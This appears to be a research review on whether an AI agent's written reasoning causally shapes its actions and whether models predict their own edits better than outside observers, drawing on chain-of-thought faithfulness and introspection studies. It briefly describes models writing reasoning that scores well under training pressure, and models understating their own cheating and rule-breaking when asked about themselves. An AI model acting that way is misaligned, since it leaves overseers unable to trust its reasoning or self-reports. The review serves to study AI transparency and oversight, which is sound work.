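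Two further tests checked whether the benefit of reasoning came from its content. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no improvement over answering immediately, so extra computing time alone didn't help. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, so the original wording probably didn't contain hidden information that helped the model. Rewarding or penalising a model for the content of its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative, because the model may learn to write what scores well.

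On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. The larger model could presumably answer more of the questions without written reasoning, which fits the argument that reasoning text is most revealing when the task is hard. How much an old model depends on its reasoning is therefore a poor guide to how much a stronger one does on the same task.

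Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, tested whether deleting a coding agent's earlier reasoning changes its next action. They stopped runs by Kimi-K3 on SWE-bench Verified and sampled the next turn 16 times with all the reasoning from earlier turns and 16 times with none of it. The next action changed significantly in 25.0% of the tested turns. When they deleted only passages that another model had marked as wasteful, such as repeated plans, it changed significantly in 3.0%, no more than chance would produce at their 5% threshold.

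The 25.0% probably understates the role of reasoning. The agent could reason again before acting, using the code and test results still in its input, and 16 samples can be too few to detect a small effect. But a different command doesn't necessarily lead to a different diff, since an agent may search for the parser differently and still make the same edit.

Tests that alter a model's reasoning could also mislead if the model notices the change and behaves differently. This may not be a serious problem, because *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models had only very modest success at detecting such changes. A deeper difficulty is that nobody can observe a model's true reasons directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that tests of faithfulness therefore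 have no gold standard and measure different things.

### When removing a plan changes nothing

Deleting a plan may have little effect even on an agent that would have obeyed a different one. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, gave agents tasks in which they could look up two pieces of information, A and B, in either order. One plan put A first, another put B first, and in some runs the agent had no plan. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna on 96 retail customer-service tasks were:

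| Plan | Runs in which the agent looked up A |
|---|---|
| A first | 90.9% |
| None | 84.9% |
| B first | 0.3% |

Deleting the A plan changed the agent's choice by only 6 percentage points, whereas replacing it with the B plan changed it by about 91. A researcher who had tried only deletion might have concluded that plans had little effect on the agent's choices.

An agent's default choice can depend on details as trivial as the order of a list. Without a plan, in a separate set of 20 retail tasks, Luna chose A 96.7% of the time when it was the first record in the list, and never chose it when the researchers reversed the list.

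Replacing an agent's plan tests whether a different plan could change the edit, not whether the original plan affected it, which is what deletion tests. If an agent would edit `parser.py` anyway, its plan to do so may have had no effect, even if a plan to edit `utils.py` would have redirected it. Li and colleagues also supplied the plans as instructions from the application's developer, so an agent's own passing remarks may have much less influence.

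### Swapping one line of reasoning for another

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested reasoning that models had written themselves. Two small Qwen models had to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. Background events sometimes locked or unlocked a file. The model was told which file had changed but not whether it was now locked, so it had to work this out from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with at most 2.3% with reasoning.

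The researchers then created pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. When the locked history kept its original reasoning, neither model ever moved the file. When it was given the reasoning from the unlocked history, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, almost exactly as often as when the file was unlocked (45 and 41). The models followed the swapped reasoning even though the history contradicted it.

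Smaller changes had much less effect. When the researchers edited only the sentences that said whether the file was locked, the model's decision to move it changed in just one pair. The models seem to have followed the conclusion or plan in the reasoning, not the individual facts behind it. Similarly, models in the poker study nearly always carried out the decision they had just written. In a coding agent, the words "I will edit `parser.py`" may influence the edit, while the diagnosis before them may have no separate effect.

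The result also varied between models. In pairs where a lock had changed since the start, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B.

### Reported beliefs and preferred actions

A model may be right about its situation and still act badly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied this in a grid world, a simple map on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step, it saw the whole map, wrote its reasoning and chose to go left, right, up or down.

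In one experiment, the researchers gave the model the map from one decision and the beginning of its reasoning from another, in which it had chosen a different move, then made it answer immediately. On average, it gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much reasoning they had transplanted, and the move it had originally chosen for that map less than 0.17.

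The researchers could produce a similar effect by adding a single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, the added sentence always switched its preference. It still did so 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95, whereas a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. But the model had to answer as soon as the sentence ended, and it might have rejected the claim if it had had more time to compare it with the map.

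Changes in what the model reported about its situation explained far less. The researchers interrupted its reasoning to ask six questions about the current state, such as whether it held the key. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes (2.1%) coincided with any of the six answers changing from right to wrong or the reverse. In 66 of the 161 cases where the model abandoned a best move for a worse one, all six answers were still correct. The reports did improve forecasts of when the model was about to abandon a best move.

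The model may still have used its beliefs despite these findings. The map stays the same while the model reasons, so its preferred move can change because it has found a shorter route, even if its beliefs about the walls and the key stay the same. A coding agent could likewise understand the parser correctly throughout and still change where it plans to put the fix. A better test would also include questions about the consequences of each option, since a change of plan may depend on those.

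### Decisions that come before the statement

Okcu and colleagues also found evidence that the model settled on a move before stating it. They forced the model to choose a move at many points in its reasoning and noted when its preference stopped changing, which was typically about halfway through. When the model explicitly committed to a move in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The reasoning before the preference settled may still have shaped the choice, since the preference switched six times on average before then.

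Other researchers have found signs that a model decides before it writes any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activity of two small models. The probe could predict with high accuracy whether the model would call a tool, using activity from just before the reasoning began. The model may already have decided by then, but the result could also arise because the prompt often makes it clear whether any available tool is suitable.

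To test for a causal effect, the researchers pushed the models' internal activity toward or away from the pattern typical of calling a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. The reasoning often justified the new choice, which resembles choice blindness in people. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool was a volume control. The unaltered model said it couldn't play the song, while the altered model reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

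However, the researchers kept altering the model's internal activity while it wrote its reasoning and its answer. This may have changed the reasoning, which then changed the choice. The experiment therefore supports a link between internal activity and action, but doesn't show that the decision was final before the reasoning began.

Some models appear to decide as they write. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to intervene. When a model answered directly, a probe could predict its decision almost perfectly at the prompt stage (0.997 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When a model reasoned first, the probe did little better than a text-only baseline for most of the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 near the end. Whether a statement comes before or after the decision may therefore depend on the model and how it normally answers.

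### False claims and incorrect patches

Most of these experiments use short tasks with few possible actions. Wang and colleagues' study of false claims is closer to ordinary software work, with 400 runs on SWE-bench Pro.

The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna to extract the 76,537 checkable claims. A second agent, built on the same model, compared each claim with the original code, the task description and the documentation, and classified 11.2% as false. Human reviewers checked a sample of the claims classified as false and confirmed 86.3% of them. The researchers used that rate to calculate their minimum of 9.6%.

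In 188 of the runs, the agent submitted an incorrect patch. The researchers worked out how to repair each patch, then searched the agent's reasoning for false claims linked to the patch's defects. A claim counted if correcting it would have given the agent a chance to avoid the defect. They found 182 such claims in 127 (67.6%) of these runs.

In one task, the agent had to stop ordinary users from creating certain reserved tags. It considered whether capital letters mattered and wrote "Probably exact." But the project converts every tag to lowercase before storing it, so a user could create the reserved tag `locked` by typing `LOCKED`.

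To test the link, the researchers replayed each run until just before the agent submitted its patch, then sent a message correcting the false claim and asked the agent to revise its work. The agent fixed the linked defect in 162 of 182 replays (89.0%), with a median revision of 13 lines. It solved the whole task in only 21 of the 182 replays (11.5%), because many patches had other defects or the tests didn't check the corrected behaviour.

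Wang and colleagues conclude that the false claims caused the defects, but the replays are better evidence that new text can steer an edit. Each correction gave the agent information that could have helped it fix the mistake, whatever had caused it. The agent might have made the same error if it had written nothing about capital letters, and a message explaining how the project stores tags would probably have fixed it then too. The two newer models fixed the defect in every replay, compared with 77.0% and 87.2% for the two older ones, so the 89.0% may partly measure how well models act on corrections.

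The study would be more convincing with a control in which the agent received only a general request to check its patch. Other work suggests that specific feedback would do better than such a request. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared targeted advice on revising a patch with self-review by the model. The targeted advice raised GPT-5-mini's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 56.2% to 63.2%, a larger gain than self-review produced. However, a control would show only how much the specific information helped, not where the original defect came from.

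False claims also appeared in 96.7% of successful runs and 98.9% of failed ones, so finding one is almost no help in judging whether a patch is correct. Failed runs contained more false claims on average (25.2, compared with 17.9 in successful runs), mainly because they contained more claims of every kind.

This doesn't rule out a causal link in particular cases. A false claim does no harm if the patch doesn't depend on it or if the agent finds the mistake in time. One agent wrongly assumed that a library would treat versions 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, then corrected itself when its own check failed. A typical failed run contains about 25 false claims, so a researcher who already knows the defect has many possible causes to choose from. The researchers showed some restraint by linking only about one claim per failed run to a defect, and none in 61 runs.

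Some of those 61 failures arose between the reasoning and the edit. In one run, the agent correctly listed a function among those it had to move to a new file. It deleted the function from the old file but never added it to the new one. Correcting the reasoning could not have prevented this, because the reasoning was right.

A stronger test would replay the run from the point where the false claim first appears. The researchers could keep the claim in some replays, remove or correct it in others, and compare how often the defect appears. Wang and colleagues avoided replaying from that early because the new patch might differ too much from the original to compare the two. With many replays of each kind, however, they could count defects instead of matching patches line by line. They would need to analyse the removed and corrected versions separately, because correcting the claim also adds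 new information.

Another test is to change the fact that the agent gives as its reason. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked models how to alter a text so that the models would classify it differently. Altering the text as suggested didn't always change the classification. A similar test of the running example would use a copy of the project in which the parser already accepts an empty last field and something else causes the crash. If the agent made the same edit and again blamed the parser for expecting a value after every comma, it would probably be repeating a familiar fix rather than acting on what it found in the code.

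## Whether an agent predicts its edits better than an outside observer

An agent's reasoning can shape its edit even if the agent knows nothing about itself that an outside observer couldn't infer from the same log. To test whether the agent has such privileged access, researchers therefore need to compare its predictions with an observer's. Psychologists made this comparison with people in the 1970s, and researchers have since tried several versions on language models, mostly with short questions rather than code changes.

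### The job-applicant experiment

Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which women read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers independently varied five facts: whether participants read that the applicant was attractive, that she had superb academic credentials, that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and that she had been in a serious car accident, and whether they expected to meet her. Participants rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how much each fact had influenced each rating.

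The researchers could calculate the true effect of each fact by comparing the ratings of participants who had and hadn't received it. They also questioned outside observers who never saw the file. They might ask an observer how much knowing that a woman was attractive would affect how much the observer liked her.

| Judgment | Correlation of participants' reports with true effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' answers |
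|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

For intelligence, the observers' answers correlated at 0.98 with the true effects, so they were at least as accurate as the participants. For the other three judgments, the observers were about as inaccurate as the participants. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on the same common beliefs. Most people know that good academic credentials suggest intelligence, but few would guess that expecting to meet someone makes people rate that person more favourably, as earlier research had found.

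Each correlation is imprecise because it compares average reports with average effects for only five facts. A correlation of 0.14 could easily arise even if the reports were fairly accurate. The close agreement between participants and observers on all four judgments is more convincing.

Nisbett and Wilson based on this experiment their criterion that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than observers' answers. By this criterion, even a correlation of 0.94 is not evidence of awareness, because the observers matched it.

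They suggested a similar check for studies in which experts, such as stockbrokers, report how much weight they give to different facts. The weights a stockbroker reports using should predict their own decisions better than the weights they guess a neighbouring stockbroker uses. Otherwise, the report may only repeat what stockbrokers learn in training.

Predicting better than an observer doesn't prove access to a mental process either, since people also know things about their past reactions and intentions that an observer doesn't. An agent could likewise predict better because it has read something the observer hasn't.

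### Models trained to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, applied a version of this test to language models. They asked a model about a property of the answer it would give to a prompt, such as the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would have written "Fuji" should say "u". The models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

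The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested how well both predicted the first model's behaviour on new kinds of prompt. If the first model's predictions depended only on patterns in those examples, the second should have done about as well.

| Behaviour to predict | Model predicting itself | Other model |
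|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B's answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Whether Llama gives in to hints or challenges | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so a difference in general ability can't explain the first two rows. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a Claude model. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (35.4% against 21.7%), although this extra training included no examples of self-prediction.

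Binder and colleagues suggest that the models did this by *self-simulation*, in which a model internally computes the answer it would give, then identifies the property it was asked about. Self-simulation doesn't require information about why the model would give that answer. Similarly, a person can predict which dish they will order by imagining the menu and choosing one, without knowing what made it appealing.

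Self-simulation would also explain where the models failed. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the main character's name in a story, or the length of their response. A model probably can't simulate such a long answer in the computation it does before writing its first word. A code change is usually long too, and it often depends on test results that the agent hasn't seen yet.

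### Does a model know itself or only resemble itself?

A model might predict its own behavior better than GPT-4o can simply because the two models differ. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 open-weight models, some of them nearly identical, such as versions of one model trained from different random starting values.

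One study gave each model pairs of sentences that differed in a small grammatical detail. It measured the model's preference directly, by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. It also asked the model which sentence was better or whether a sentence was acceptable. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model.

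The researchers found no advantage for self-prediction. The more similar two models were, the more one model's answers tended to agree with the other's probabilities, but a model's answers agreed with its own probabilities no more than this trend would predict. The correlations between answers and probabilities were low, never above 0.25. The researchers also found no advantage in a second experiment, in which the models chose the next word of a text.

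These results show that the second model in such a test should be as similar to the first as possible. They don't show that Binder and colleagues were wrong, since Song and colleagues studied a different ability and didn't train the models to predict themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a middle position on the two studies. It accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to a model's access to its own learned concepts, but holds that this advantage doesn't show awareness of how the model processes information.

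### Reporting how options were weighed

Self-simulation is a less obvious explanation when a model reports what influenced its choices. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences to report. They invented 100 characters, each facing a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Random weights on the attributes determined each character's preferences.

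The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character but never showed them the weights. They then used each model's choices between new options to estimate the weights it had learned, and separately asked it how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The reported and learned weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Before this training, the models reported weights that were almost unrelated to the learned ones (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01).

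Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models also reported more accurately on choices they hadn't been trained to make, with correlations rising from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

The original models are a weak baseline for an outside observer because they weren't given the characters' choices. An observer with all 50 of a character's choices could probably estimate the weights fairly well, but the experiment didn't include such an observer. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the trained models introspected. Training on the choices may have taught them to describe the matching preferences as a side effect, without any introspection.

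### Later tests with better observers

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) repeated Binder's comparison on mistakes and other unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B misread a function with parameters named `max` and `min`, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, it gave the wrong range in only one of 30. They could therefore ask a model whether such a change to the prompt would alter its behaviour, then check the answer by making the change.

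Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on 23,944 examples about themselves and, separately, on the same number about each other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Both approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which was given only the transcript.

The evidence conflicts even on narrow versions of this task. Binder and colleagues found no advantage when models predicted the effect of a hint, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Belinda Li and others that did find one, using the same two models that Karvonen and colleagues used. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, a model may need to learn its general tendencies from examples before any private information helps, and 23,944 examples might not be enough for that on varied tasks.

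Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found evidence for privileged access in a different way. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Another model then predicted what the first would say about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. Because a predictor that is already accurate has little room to improve, the researchers measured the share of its errors that the explanation removed:

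normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The gain from a model's own explanations ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across 18 models. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. A model's own explanation therefore seems to contain information specific to that model. However, about 6% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

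Blandfort and Pawar (2026) report the most pessimistic results in *Strangers to Themselves*. They asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, cheat on a task or break a company's rules. They then correlated the predictions with the models' measured behaviour across situations, using nine sets of tests.

| Source of the prediction | Mean correlation with the model's behaviour |
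|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a general description | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The second and third rows resemble the stockbroker check. A model's answers about itself were no better than its answers about AI agents in general, so they probably came from general beliefs. Models also reported less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about agents in general. The newest models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge, although the data can't rule out a small one.

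These findings may not apply to a coding agent that has just read the relevant files. Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked about rates of behaviour over many situations, while a coding agent would predict a single change. In the tests with long tool-use tasks, the models saw only the starting point, so they may have failed because the rest of the task was hard to foresee.

The results may conflict partly because the studies measured different things. A model may be able to anticipate its next answer without knowing its general habits. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

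In August 2026, a forum writer argued that research on machine introspection had dropped the comparison with an outside observer that made Nisbett and Wilson's argument persuasive. The writer surveyed 101 of the forum's posts about introspection, 22 of them on language models, and reported that none compared a model with such an observer. A survey of one forum can't support a claim about the research as a whole, and the second model in Binder's 2024 experiment had already served much the same purpose. But the writer is right that a high self-prediction score means little until we know how well an outsider would predict the same behavior.

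### A sealed test for coding agents

The forum post also proposed a test in which the system and outside observers each predict the system's later behaviour, and the system never sees its own prediction again. A version for coding agents could work as follows.

The researchers let the agent read the project and pause it just before its first edit. They copy the conversation and, only in the copy, ask which files the agent will change and how, for example by adding a test, modifying a function or removing a setting. They record the answer and discard the copy. The original run then continues without the question in its conversation, and the researchers compare the prediction with the resulting diff.

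Other predictors answer the same question.

| Predictor | What it sees | What the comparison helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, in the discarded copy | Everything in its input so far | Its accuracy |
| A reader of the task alone | The bug report and the list of files | How much the task gives away |
| Another model | The same trajectory up to the pause | How much the agent's work so far gives away |
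| The same model, told that it is predicting another agent | The same trajectory up to the pause | Whether asking about "itself" makes any difference |

The agent's prediction must stay out of its context, because an agent that predicts it will edit `utils.py` and later reads that prediction may treat it as a plan. Plans can have a very large effect, as they did on GPT-5.6 Luna in the retail tasks. An agent that followed all its own predictions would score 100% without any self-knowledge, an advantage an outside observer wouldn't have because the agent never sees the observer's predictions.

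Researchers could measure this effect by leaving the prediction in the conversation in some runs and hiding it from the agent in others. If accuracy were 85% when the prediction was hidden and 95% when it was visible, the extra 10 points would come from the agent's response to having made or seen the prediction.

Existing forecasts by coding agents don't meet this condition. *ANTE* (2026) describes an agent that predicts, before each tool call, whether the check it is about to run will pass. The forecast stays in the agent's own context. It is also mainly about how the code will behave, which the agent could predict well without knowing anything about itself.

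The observer needs to see the agent's trajectory as well as the task. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) looked at steps where an agent moved to a part of the project it hadn't visited before. A simple predictor that used only the latest tool output had the right destination among its top three guesses 32.6% of the time, compared with 7.2% for guesses based on how often each part came up. So if an agent outpredicts an observer who saw only the task, it may just have benefited from search results that the observer never saw.

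The agent's reasoning text is harder to control for. If the agent has already written that the fix needs a helper in `utils.py`, any reader can predict the edit. But if the harness passes the full reasoning to the agent and shows the observer only a summary, the agent may predict better because it has more information. The cleanest comparison gives both the full text. If a company doesn't release that text, researchers can remove the reasoning for both, though the agent may then behave differently than in normal use.

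If every competent agent would edit the same function in a task, predicting that edit doesn't show special knowledge of the agent being tested. Researchers could first run several other agents on each task and include enough tasks where their edits differ. They should also run the tested agent several times from the point where it was paused, since its edits may vary by chance. Otherwise, the agent's average accuracy across easy and hard tasks could look impressive for the same reason as the pooled correlation of edit sizes.

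Another approach is to look inside the model for information about future code. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method for training probes on a coding agent's internal activity to predict properties of the program up to 50 steps later. A successful probe would show that the activity contains this information, but not that the agent can report it or that an observer couldn't find it in the trajectory.

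### What a 3-point margin can show

Suppose researchers run this test on 400 tasks and count a prediction as correct if it names exactly the files the agent later changes. In this invented example, the agent is right on 85% of tasks, and another model given the same trajectory is right on 82%.

| Tasks | Number | Agent correct | Observer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other agents all change the same files | 320 | 304 (95%) | 304 (95%) |
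| Other agents change different files | 80 | 36 (45%) | 24 (30%) |
| All | 400 | 340 (85%) | 328 (82%) |

The 3-point margin is 12 tasks. Suppose only the agent was right on 30 tasks, only the observer was right on 18, and both were right or both wrong on the rest. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of any difference. With four times as many tasks and the same proportions, such a split would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

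A small overall advantage can also hide a larger one on some of the tasks. Here the agent has no advantage on the 320 predictable tasks and a 15-point advantage on the other 80. Researchers should decide how to divide the tasks before they see the scores, because otherwise they could search for a group in which the agent happened to do well.

Even if an agent reliably predicts its edits better than an observer does, the advantage could come from self-simulation. When asked which files it will change, the agent may work out the fix and then list the files that fix would touch. Suppose the parser needs a helper function, and the agent tends to put helpers in `utils.py` while the observer tends to put them beside the code that uses them. The agent will predict its edit correctly because it has the habit, even if it couldn't describe the habit. Its better prediction therefore doesn't show that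 it knows why it chooses `utils.py`.

The same model can run the same simulation when told that it is predicting another agent. If it also scores 85%, the advantage probably comes from sharing the agent's habits rather than from predicting itself. Researchers could also compare immediate answers with answers that follow written reasoning. Binder's results on long outputs suggest that an agent may be unable to simulate a whole edit before it starts writing, but it can draft the fix in its reasoning and see which files the draft changes. If the advantage appears only when the agent can do this, it probably comes from drafting.

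If the margin is zero, the test provides no evidence of privileged access, but the agent may still have some. A stronger observer could lack the agent's private information and still match its accuracy by understanding the code better. To check, researchers could show the observer the agent's sealed prediction and let it revise its own. If the observer's accuracy rose from 82% to 88%, it would have gained 6 of the 18 points available, a normalised gain of 33%. The agent's prediction would have added something the observer hadn't worked out alone, although that might only be a better analysis of the code.

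What a tie means also depends on how accurate both predictors are. In the job-applicant experiment, participants and observers tied on intelligence because both were right, and on the other three judgments because both were mostly wrong. If an agent and an observer both score 85%, the agent's statement is still a good forecast. A developer can use it to spot a conflict with a colleague's work or stop an unwanted edit before it happens, without running a second model to read the trajectory. In everyday use, the prediction doesn't need to be sealed, since a developer who has approved a plan wants the agent to follow it.
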